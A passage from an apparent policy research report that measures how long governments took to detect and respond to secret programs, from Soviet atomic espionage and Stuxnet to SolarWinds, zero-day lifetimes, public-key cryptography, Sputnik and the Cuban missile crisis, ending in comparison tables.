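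American analysts had taken only 10 to 22 months to recognise the Soviet bomb program, so spies did not give the Soviet Union an unusually short program lag. Their great advantage was that they could supply the other side's technical papers, about 10,000 pages in total according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The Americans knew that a Soviet program existed but misjudged its progress by four years. The Soviet spies included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked first in Britain and then on the American project, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist who offered his services in 1944. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, also supplied a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

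The Soviet Union also received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate spies. This gave its scientists confidence that the design was genuine, which mattered because they had reason to fear execution if their first test failed. The CIA had no second source like this for Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories.

This case differed from the Soviet biological program probably because insiders could reach a foreign government more easily. Fuchs and Hall were communists who wanted to help the Soviet Union, and they lived in countries where a scientist could meet a stranger without much trouble. Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York. The Manhattan Project also needed so many scientists so quickly that it could not be very selective. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs as a spy until 1949, eight years after he first passed on secrets. At Biopreparat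 the KGB watched the staff, and a scientist who objected to the work had no safe way to contact a foreigner, so Pasechnik could do it only on a trip to France.

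## Secret software and cryptography: detection from days to decades

Half of the intrusions that one large security company investigates are now detected within two weeks. But one sabotage program went unrecognised for 20 years, and the British government kept a discovery in cryptography secret for almost 28 years. Detection times vary this much because code and ideas leave almost no trace until somebody uses them.

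Building a cyberweapon doesn't require a conspicuous facility such as a reactor hall or launch pad. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) estimated that five to ten core developers may have written Stuxnet, the best-known cyberweapon, in about six months. They would have needed industrial equipment to test it on, but ordinary factories buy the same equipment. A spy can also easily copy code while leaving the original in place. Governments therefore tend to learn of a cyberweapon only when somebody uses it on a computer they can examine, and an attacker can delay detection by using it rarely or quietly.

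### Stuxnet and fast16

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant. Its oldest known trace dates from 3 November 2005, when its makers registered four web addresses for controlling it, disguised as an advertising agency's site. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reconstructed this early history for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5*. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the developers tested the code in the United States in early 2006, President Bush then authorised the operation, and a Dutch mole installed the code in Iran in autumn 2007.

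This first version waited about 30 days for the plant to settle into steady operation and recorded the normal readings. It then closed valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six groups while it played the recorded readings back, so the operators would have seen nothing wrong. It could spread only through the project files that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. On 15 November 2007 someone submitted a copy to a public service that scans suspicious files, but nobody recognised it as Stuxnet until Symantec did in 2013.

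Later versions of Stuxnet spread more aggressively, which led to its discovery. The March 2010 version exploited an unknown flaw in Windows to run automatically from a USB stick. Computers outside Natanz began to crash, and on 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported the program. By 6 August, Symantec had worked out that it could secretly reprogram industrial controllers. The March version went undetected for less than three months after its first known infection, a less aggressive version from June 2009 for almost a year, and the least aggressive version for more than five years. Symantec found the least aggressive version partly because clues in the newer code pointed to older versions.

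No Iranian assessment from the time is public. But by 22 August 2010, infected computers in Iran had stopped contacting Stuxnet's servers. Falliere and colleagues thought Iran was most likely blocking the connections. If Iran recognised the attack between June and August, it did so two and a half to three years after installation, and about four and a half years after the first successful test.

Another sabotage program from the same period, fast16, stayed hidden much longer. It falsified computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the program lowered the pressure figures once the simulated uranium reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that only an implosion could produce. The code is dated 30 August 2005. Such dates can be false, as those in the first Stuxnet appear to be, but other evidence also suggests about 2005.

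A leaked tool from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, mentioned fast16 in 2017, and somebody uploaded a sample to a scanning site that October. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne found the sample in 2019 but could not decipher it for years. He and a colleague deciphered it with the help of AI and published their analysis in April 2026, more than 20 years after the date in the code. Experts believe the target was Iran, but it is not publicly known whether the Iranians ever noticed.

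### SolarWinds

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into American agencies in 2020 by tampering with Orion, a program the agencies trusted to manage their computer networks. The Russians altered Orion while SolarWinds, the Texas company that sold it, was building the software. Customers then installed a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, as part of a routine update.

Accounts differ on when the operation began. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, dates the first breach to as early as January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive. The company's own *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* had earlier reported no suspicious activity before September 2019. The Russians apparently tested their method in an October 2019 release and began inserting the real backdoor on 20 February 2020. Customers started receiving it around March, and the compromise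 affected more than 18,000 of them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In June the Russians removed their code from the company's systems.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, and FireEye published its findings the next day. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on 13 December. The government had therefore recognised the attack by then, 297 days after the first build with the backdoor.

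But the Justice Department had already seen part of it in late May 2020, when it noticed a server running a trial copy of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system. It did not realise what it had found, according to a Wired investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The government's processing lag was therefore about six and a half months. SolarWinds had also looked into two customers' reports that it later thought were related. It examined one of them with the customer and two outside security firms but did not find the cause.

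### How long intruders go unnoticed

Individual cases like these are probably unusual, because people write about the worst ones. The security company Mandiant publishes a broader measure called dwell time, the number of days between the first evidence of an intruder in a network and the intruder's detection. Its *M-Trends* report on 2011 gave a median of 416 days, and 94 per cent of the victims learned of the intrusion from outsiders.

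The median has since fallen by more than 95 per cent. The figures in the table come from Mandiant's reports and from summaries of them by Missouri State University (2013), Windows Incident Response's *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), ITWeb, HITB's *Mandiant*, Reed (2023) and Fixed Intel. The years are approximate because some editions cover periods starting in October.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Source |
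|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | Mandiant |
| 2012 | 243 | Missouri State University |
| 2013 | 229 | Windows Incident Response |
| 2014 | 205 | Windows Incident Response |
| 2015 | 146 | Fixed Intel |
| 2016 | 99 | ITWeb |
| 2017 | 101 | ITWeb |
| 2018 | 78 | M-Trends 2019 |
| 2019 | 56 | M-Trends 2020 |
| 2020 | 24 | HITB |
| 2021 | 21 | HITB |
| 2022 | 16 | Reed |
| 2023 | 10 | Fixed Intel |
| 2024 | 11 | Fixed Intel |
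| 2025 | 14 | Mandiant |

Part of the fall is real improvement. In 2011, 6 per cent of victims discovered the intrusion themselves, and in 2025, 52 per cent did. Reed also reports Mandiant's view that companies and agencies now share more information about attacks.

However, attackers have changed too. In discussing the 2021 figure, IT Brew's *A low ‘dwell time’ reflects a high-speed security landscape* (2022) noted that attackers as well as defenders were working faster. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and then demand money, so they have to reveal themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the attackers were the first to tell the victim in 14 per cent of all cases in 2025 and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases. More ransomware cases in the sample shorten the median, even if nobody gets better at catching spies.

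Espionage intrusions are the better comparison for government programs, and they still go undetected for much longer than other intrusions. In 2025 the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies hide in network devices where ordinary security software cannot run, went undetected for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM they could no longer tell how it had got in.

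Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody found and asked it to investigate, so the true median must be longer, by an unknown amount. The longest intrusion in its report on 2014 lasted 2,982 days, more than eight years.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Attackers often break into computers through a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw for which the software's maker has not yet released a fix. Someone who knows of the flaw can write code to take advantage of it, called an exploit, and keep it for later. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied how long these flaws stay secret, using records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, had obtained the records from an anonymous research group. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products.

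For each flaw, Ablon and Bogart counted from the day the group decided it was worth exploiting to the day an outsider made it public. Outsiders had disclosed only 75 of the 207. Many of the others had no observed disclosure date, so the researchers used the statistical methods for estimating human life expectancy. From the 127 exploits with good enough dates, they estimated an average life of 6.9 years (likely range 5.4 to 8.8). A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of software reliably predicted which flaws would last.

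They also estimated that outsiders disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. This does not fit easily with the average. If people discover flaws at a constant rate, the chance that one is still secret after t years is

S = e^(−t/6.9)

and 13 to 14 per cent should become public in the first year. The lower figure is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, so it gives little weight to years with many discoveries. Neither number is precise enough to justify the decimal point.

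The study measured public disclosure, but as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, a government that keeps a flaw secret worries more that a rival has found it and is keeping it secret too. A rival might find the flaw years before the public does, or never. The 6.9 years therefore measure how long a flaw stays unknown to software makers and the public, and are weak evidence of how quickly one government detects what another has.

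### Public-key cryptography

An idea can be even easier to hide than a flaw in software. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret paper that the recipient could instead publish one key for locking messages and keep a different one for unlocking them. But he had no practical way to do it.

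Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. He later said that it took him about half an hour one evening, and that he kept it in his head because security rules forbade him to write it down at home. His paper is dated 20 November 1973. In the more general form that came later, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and another number e. A sender turns a message m into

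c = m^e mod n

which means the remainder after dividing m^e by n. The recipient recovers the message as c^d mod n, where d is a number such that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11 and e = 3, for example, d is 7. The message 4 becomes 31, and 31 turns back into 4. An eavesdropper who could split n into p and q could work out d, but this is very hard when the primes are large. Cocks used the special case in which e equals n.

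GCHQ did little with the discovery at first, partly because computers were too slow. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the same basic idea without knowing about Ellis. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the method above. Other people thus had the idea within seven years and the method within four, but GCHQ did not acknowledge its earlier work until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis had the idea.

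Those 28 years are how long the public took to find out. The NSA knew much earlier, but only because GCHQ told it. A Soviet spy, Geoffrey Prime, worked at GCHQ until 1977, so Moscow may have known too, but there is no public evidence that it did. According to Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001), Diffie had heard a rumour by 1982 and went to see Ellis, who would say only that Diffie and his colleagues had done more with the idea than GCHQ had.

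Outsiders may notice the effects of a secret idea and misread them. By 1974 IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and the NSA asked the company to keep it quiet. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, the American government's cipher for civilian use, to resist this attack. Critics noticed that parts of the design were unexplained and suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it. In 1994 IBM confirmed that it had known about the attack and had designed the cipher to resist it.

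### Which lags belong to governments

Only Stuxnet and SolarWinds give lags for governments, and in both cases a private company made the discovery.

| Case | From | To | Length | Whose lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, program lag | By 3 November 2005 | 17 June to 22 August 2010 | At least 4 years 7 months | Iranian government | McDonald and colleagues; Falliere and colleagues |
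| Stuxnet, from installation | Autumn 2007 | 17 June to 22 August 2010 | 2½ to 3 years | Iranian government | Zero Day; Falliere and colleagues |
| fast16 | About 30 August 2005 | April 2026 | More than 20 years | Security companies and the public | Zero Day; Symantec |
| SolarWinds, from first access | January or September 2019 | 13 December 2020 | 15 to 23 months | US government | GAO; SolarWinds |
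| SolarWinds, from first backdoored build | 20 February 2020 | 13 December 2020 | 297 days | US government | SolarWinds; GAO |
| SolarWinds, processing lag | Late May 2020 | 13 December 2020 | About 6½ months | US government | Schneier on Security; GAO |
| Public-key cryptography, to rediscovery | January 1970 | November 1976 | Almost 7 years | Academic researchers | Ellis; Diffie and Hellman |
| Public-key cryptography, to acknowledgement | January 1970 | December 1997 | Almost 28 years | The public | GCHQ |

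Mandiant's medians come mostly from companies, which can monitor their own networks. A government looking for a foreign program usually has to wait until the program reaches a network the government can monitor.

### What AI has changed so far

AI had not clearly changed dwell times by the end of 2025. Attackers were using it to write malware and more convincing lures, and one password-stealing program used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for files. But Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to more espionage and to North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false identities. These figures predate the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

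Attackers became much faster. In 2022, gangs that specialise in breaking in typically took more than eight hours to hand a victim over to a second gang, but by 2025 the median was 22 seconds. Mandiant attributes this to closer cooperation between the gangs, not to AI. Even so, detecting a break-in after several days does little to stop attackers who hand over a victim within seconds.

The lifetime of secret flaws is more likely to have changed. Ablon and Bogart's data end in March 2016, long before AI was good at finding flaws in code. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had discovered a flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about. If defenders can do this routinely, Ablon and Bogart's estimate of 6.9 years is too long for flaws today. But nobody has repeated the study with recent data, and attackers can run the same searches.

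## From recognition to policy: how long governments took to act

Governments usually took a first step within days or months of recognising a threat. New budgets and laws took most of a year, and some responses never reduced the threat.

The first decision is an order to act. The commitment comes when a government backs that order with money, forces or a law, and the effect comes when the threat shrinks, for instance when the missiles are removed. The response lag ends at the first decision, even if that decision is a minor step, as it was at Dimona.

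### The quarantine of Cuba

President Kennedy and his advisers learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962. According to the JFK Library, they began that day to weigh an air strike and invasion against a naval quarantine. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* recounts that all the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the missiles and then invade. Kennedy chose the quarantine and announced it on 22 October, six days after the briefing. It took effect at 10 a.m. on 24 October, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and on 28 October Khrushchev announced he would remove the missiles.

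Kennedy could move this fast partly because the armed forces had already done the planning. HistoryNet reports that the Joint Chiefs had finished plans for air strikes, a quarantine and an invasion by that summer. On 1 October Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, met the Chiefs to discuss Cuba, a meeting also recorded in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba*. Analysts told them that some intelligence pointed to medium-range missiles in western Cuba. According to a chronology on a website about Soviet rocket forces, McNamara told the Atlantic commander after the meeting to be ready to start a blockade. A plane photographed the missiles two weeks later. By 21 October the Chiefs had told commanders that the blockade would probably begin 24 to 48 hours after the president's speech, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of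 Staff to Certain Military Commands*.

Kennedy also had limited time to act, because Soviet crews in Cuba were still preparing missiles. He told the National Security Council that more would become operational during a blockade, according to the minutes in JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026). General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the Chiefs favoured an air strike the following Tuesday, when their forces could be ready.

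The quarantine mainly gave the two governments time to negotiate. It could stop new deliveries, but not work on the missiles already in Cuba, and reconnaissance flights on 24 and 25 October showed the sites nearing readiness. President Kennedy offered a guarantee not to attack Cuba, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev then agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

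A faster response might have been much worse. At the same council meeting, Taylor said he did not share McNamara's fear that using nuclear weapons in Cuba would provoke a nuclear response. Neither man knew that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had ordered an air strike in the first day or two, those troops might have used them against an American invasion.

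### Two bombing raids

Doubts about the evidence delayed Britain by some weeks in 1943. By the end of May Duncan Sandys, the minister investigating the German rocket, was confident enough to recommend an early attack on Peenemünde (Military Intelligence Museum, *1943 Operation Hydra*). But Lord Cherwell still dismissed the rocket as "a mare's nest" (Weapons and Warfare). On 26 June intelligence officers wrote that bombing the site was the only immediate countermeasure they could see, and that Hitler reportedly wanted the rocket in use within months (German History in Documents and Images, *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets*, 1943).

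The War Cabinet's Defence Committee settled the argument on 29 June by deciding to bomb. The raid had to wait 49 days, until the night of 17 August, because the bombers needed longer nights to fly that far in darkness. Counting from Sandys's report of 17 May, the British took three months to act.

John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, later wrote in an account published by The National Archives that the raid delayed the German weapons by six months. He put the dead at 250 scientific workers, but most of those killed were foreign labourers in a nearby camp. Later historians have generally put the delay closer to two months. Even two months probably helped, because by the time the first V-2s reached London in September 1944, Allied armies had overrun the part of the French coast from which the Germans had planned to launch them.

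Israel faced a firmer deadline at Al Kibar, since bombing a reactor after it has started running can scatter radioactive material. American officials recognised the Syrian reactor in spring 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September, three to six months later. Israel had probably recognised it slightly earlier. George W. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked him to bomb the site. Bush declined because American analysts had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The two governments had much the same evidence, but Israel was closer to Syria and needed less proof. The raid removed the threat at once, and Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

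### The hydrogen bomb and NSC 68

Truman had no such deadline after the first Soviet nuclear test. He announced the test on 23 September 1949 and waited 130 days, until 31 January 1950, to announce that the United States would pursue a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that releases energy by fusing light atoms. The response lag was 132 to 134 days, counting from recognition on 19 to 21 September. *Atomic Shield* (1969), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan, reports that Truman approved an expansion of atomic bomb production in October 1949. But officials had begun planning the expansion before the Soviet test, so it is not clearly a response.

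Scientists and officials spent most of the four months arguing. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met on 29 and 30 October and opposed an all-out effort, largely because they thought such a bomb would be a weapon for killing civilians (Atomic Archive, *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, 1949). The commission then warned Truman that Congress would not wait long. It reported in a memorandum that members of Congress had come back from the weapons laboratories wanting an immediate program at the highest priority (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Senator Brien McMahon planned to call his full committee together within weeks.

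The decision was vague. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, directed the commission only "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The acting defense secretary recalled in a later memorandum that Truman had left the commission and the Defense Department to settle the scale and pace of the work (Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*). No one knew how to build the weapon, either. In August 1950, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory still could not say whether any version was feasible, and they complained that they had too few staff (Los Alamos, *Status of the Thermonuclear Program*, 1950). The first full test came on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's announcement.

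The American decision did not slow the Soviet Union, which had begun its own high-priority program at about the same time and tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. Supporters of the decision could fairly reply that they had wanted only to avoid coming second and had never expected to stop the Soviet program.

On the same day in January, Truman ordered a review of the country's whole strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the work, and his group circulated its report, NSC 68, on 14 April 1950, 205 to 207 days after recognition. NSC 68 called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces and warned of a possible disaster in 1954 if existing programs continued. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later admitted that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision.

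Truman did not act on NSC 68 at first. He wanted to hold down military spending, so he asked for a study of what the plan would cost (Council on Foreign Relations, *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*). Because the predicted danger was four years away, he did not yet have to choose between higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the government had neither approved the plan nor carried it out (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, 2000). Truman signed NSC 68 that September, a year after the Soviet test. The Council on Foreign Relations puts military spending for the 1951 fiscal year at $58 billion, compared with the $13 billion Truman had proposed.

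The first response to the Soviet bomb took four months, but the large budget took a year and came only after the Korean War began. As Burr points out, having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support the North Korean invasion that started the war. Stalin had kept his program secret partly to avoid provoking an American build-up. Historians still disagree about whether Nitze's group judged Soviet intentions correctly or exaggerated the threat.

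### Sputnik and Congress

Eisenhower took his first step on 8 October 1957, four days after Sputnik's launch, when he asked the defense secretary to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C rocket to launch an American satellite. The order did not reach the Army's rocket team in Alabama until 8 November, according to NASA's history of its own origins. The team then needed only 84 days to launch Explorer I, because the rocket already existed.

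The delay was probably because Eisenhower was not very worried about Sputnik itself. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes how intelligence agencies had forewarned him, though not the public. He even saw an advantage in the launch, because no country had protested when the satellite passed overhead, which set a precedent for the American spy satellites he wanted. On 9 October he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. Many Americans took this as evidence that he was out of touch. They saw Sputnik as proof that the Soviet Union had a working intercontinental missile, which the United States still lacked.

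The larger responses took longer. Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, on 7 February 1958 (History of Information, *ARPA is Founded*), 126 days after Sputnik. He could set up this agency inside the Defense Department, but creating NASA, a civilian space agency, required a law. He proposed the law to Congress on 2 April and signed it on 29 July, 298 days after the launch, according to a NASA chronology. NASA opened on 1 October.

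Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which funded science and mathematics teaching, on 2 September 1958, according to EBSCO. This was 333 days after Sputnik's launch. Even this was quick for an education law. The Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the three previous Congresses, but all had failed in the House, according to a Senate history quoted by STS Infrastructures. After Sputnik, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested presenting the next bill as a defence measure, and its sponsors put "defense" in the name, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The law could not help counter Soviet missiles for years, because the students it funded first had to graduate.

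### Confronting a partner

In 1989 American and British leaders needed the cooperation of the Soviet government, which they were about to accuse of developing germ weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik defected and began describing the Soviet germ-weapons network in late October. President Bush met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December but did not raise the subject, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). The Berlin Wall had fallen three weeks earlier, and the two men had Germany's future to discuss.

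Hoffman writes that the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, less than five months after the defection. The May date is better supported because a Soviet deputy foreign minister took detailed notes of the protest, and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the program on 15 May. That makes the response lag about six and a half months from the defection, or two to six weeks if recognition came only in April 1990.

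The protest achieved little at first. Two days after Zaikov's letter, James Baker, the American secretary of state, handed his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the program. In August Shevardnadze replied, "We have no biological weapons", an answer officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen high-level American and British approaches between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which succeeded. Gorbachev may not have been able to end the program even if he had wanted to, because Soviet officials were misleading him too.

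Inspections helped somewhat but stopped early. After the first visits in January 1991, Russia agreed in September 1992 to give more access. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1999), officials had seen only four sites under that agreement, the last in January 1994. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

The United States had to win over other governments to respond to Iran's hidden plant at Fordow. Obama had heard about the plant by January 2009, but he and his allies did not disclose it until 25 September, at least eight months later. Russia and China could each veto new United Nations sanctions. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 on 9 June 2010, 257 days after the disclosure and at least 16 months after American recognition. The sanctions covered Iran's whole nuclear program, so Fordow was only one reason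 for them.

Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow in December 2011 anyway. It agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to stop, resumed in 2019 after the United States left the deal, and continued until American aircraft bombed the plant in June 2025.

### What separated days from months

Having a prepared option seems not to have been enough to produce a fast response. In 1957 the Army had a suitable rocket but waited a month for the president's order. In 1962 the Navy also had a suitable plan, and its ships were enforcing the quarantine eight days after the president's briefing. The main difference was probably the deadline. Kennedy expected more missiles to be ready each day, while Eisenhower thought a few weeks' delay in launching a satellite would do no military harm. Kennedy also did not need a new law or another government's vote.

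| Case | Recognition | First decision and response lag | Money, law or force | Effect on the threat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 17 May to 29 June 1943 | 29 June 1943: 0 to 43 days | Raid, 17 August 1943: 49 to 92 days | Delay of about 2 to 6 months | Military Intelligence Museum; The National Archives |
| Soviet bomb | 19 to 21 September 1949 | Hydrogen bomb, 31 January 1950: 132 to 134 days | NSC 68 signed, September 1950: about 12 months | Soviet program continued | Burr; Truman; Council on Foreign Relations |
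| Sputnik | 4 October 1957 | Backup rocket, 8 October 1957: 4 days | ARPA: 126 days; space law: 298 days; education law: 333 days | No early effect on Soviet missiles | NASA; History of Information; EBSCO |
| Missiles in Cuba | 16 October 1962 | Quarantine announced, 22 October: 6 days | Quarantine in force, 24 October: 8 days | Withdrawal announced after 12 days | Office of the Historian; JFK: The Last Speech |
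| Soviet germ weapons | October 1989 to April 1990 | Joint protest, 14 May 1990: 2 weeks to 6½ months | None at first | Soviet denials until 1992 | Hoffman; Leitenberg |
| Al Kibar | Spring 2007 | Date of Israel's decision not established | Israeli strike, 6 September 2007: 3 to 6 months | Reactor destroyed | U.S. government |
| Fordow | By January 2009 | Disclosure, 25 September 2009: at least 8 months | UN sanctions, 9 June 2010: at least 16 months | Enrichment began in 2011 | White House; Security Council |

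### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American analysts greatly overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would soon have. In December 1957 they judged that it could have 500 ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they had lowered the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200 launchers. In September 1961 they estimated that it had only 10 to 25, which they later decided was still somewhat high. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, described these estimates in a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

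The analysts had detected nearly all the successful Soviet test flights and knew the missile's range and general design. But they could not see how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, or search most of the country for launch sites. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed them. They also reasoned that the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles without their finding firm evidence of it. This was sensible while they could see so little, but it meant that they did not lower their estimate when they found nothing.

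Analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. New evidence in 1961 let analysts identify deployment sites with confidence for the first time, and the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains their corrected estimate. The Air Force's intelligence chief still believed that the Soviet Union already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, and he dissented from the estimate.

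By then the supposed gap had helped shape the 1960 election, in which Kennedy campaigned on it. McNamara recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he only later understood that the Air Force and the CIA had produced separate estimates. The United States went on to build a very large force, which in 1967 included 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). He conceded in the same speech that the country would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. A critic in The New York Review of Books argued that McNamara's surrender to Kennedy on the missile gap had wasted billions of dollars and increased the danger.

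The false estimate cannot explain the whole build-up, because Kennedy and McNamara knew by September 1961 that the gap did not exist and still kept buying missiles. They were also under pressure from the armed services and Congress, and cutting the program would have meant admitting that Kennedy's campaign claim was wrong. The build-up may have made the Cuban missile crisis more likely. The Office of the Historian explains the Soviet missiles in Cuba as an attempt to deter an American invasion, while many historians think Khrushchev also wanted a cheap way to offset the growing American lead.

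## Whether the lags cluster

The program lags do not cluster around a typical length. In these cases, governments recognised a program between about five months and nine years after the decision to start it, and the kind of evidence the program gave off is a weak predictor of the lag. The kind of evidence may better predict how soon governments recognised a capability once it worked, but the sample is too small to be sure.

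### The cases side by side

In the table, ≤ marks an upper limit and ≥ a lower limit. A minus sign means a government recognised the program before it worked, and a dash means the lag is unknown or does not apply. "Public" means the lag runs until outsiders found out, because no released document shows when a government recognised the program. The earlier tables give the dates and sources.

| Case | Main signature | Program lag | Capability lag | Processing lag | Response lag |
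|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Fallout | 10–22 months | 21–23 days | 16–18 days | 132–134 days |
| Chinese bomb | Pressure wave, radio pulse, fallout | ≤ 5 years | 10 hours | — | — |
| Indian tests, 1974 and 1998 | India's announcements | — | Under a day | — | — |
| Soviet R-7 missile | Flight | — | ≤ 44 days | — | 4 days after Sputnik |
| Chinese glider | Flight | — | ≤ 81 days | — | — |
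| Dimona | Construction, human reports | 5–6 years | −3 years (reactor); 2–7 years (bomb) | 18–31 months | 7 days |
| Natanz | Excavation, purchases | 6 months–2½ years | −1 year | 6 months | — |
| Fordow | Tunnels | ≤ 6–7 years | −3 years | — | ≥ 8 months |
| Al Kibar | Building, photographs from inside | 5–6½ years | Slightly negative | 5–6½ years | 3–6 months (Israel) |
| Yongbyon hall | None visible from above | 19 months | Days | 14–19 months | — |
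| Iraqi enrichment | Plants and equipment | 9 years | — | — | — |
| V-2 | Rockets in photographs | 7 years | 7–9 months | 3½ years | 0–43 days |
| Missiles in Cuba | Launch sites | 145 days | Slightly negative | 25 days | 6 days |
| Chinese silos | Domes in a grid | ≤ 5 and ≤ 16 months (public) | Negative | — | — |
| Soviet germ weapons | Anthrax outbreak, then a defector | 8 years (one site); 18 years (network) | — | 10–11 months (one site) | 2 weeks–6½ months |
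| Iraqi germ weapons | Few outward traces | 5–7 years from restart; 14–16 from 1974 | ≤ 2 months | — | — |
| German nerve agents | Captured shells | 7–8 years | 3 years | 21–23 months | — |
| Novichok | Insider | 21 years (public) | — | — | — |
| British bomb project, seen from Moscow | Spies | 2–2½ years | −33 to −40 months | 6–12 months | — |
| Stuxnet | Infected computers | ≥ 4 years 7 months | 4½ years | — | — |
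| SolarWinds | Stolen hacking tools | 15–23 months | 297 days | 6½ months | ≤ 1 day |
| fast16 | Computer code | ≥ 20 years (public) | 20 years (public) | — | — |
| Public-key cryptography | None | 28 years (public) | 24 years (public) | — | — |

Some of these entries could change. For example, the capability lag for Al Kibar would be close to zero if construction ended in April 2007, the date given in a CIA video described in The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*. The table leaves out the unexplained flash that an American satellite recorded in September 1979, a possible nuclear test, because there is no agreed date when anyone identified it.

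Eleven of the cases have a processing lag, and the median lag is about ten months. First responses usually took less time, from a day to a few months.

### Testing for clusters

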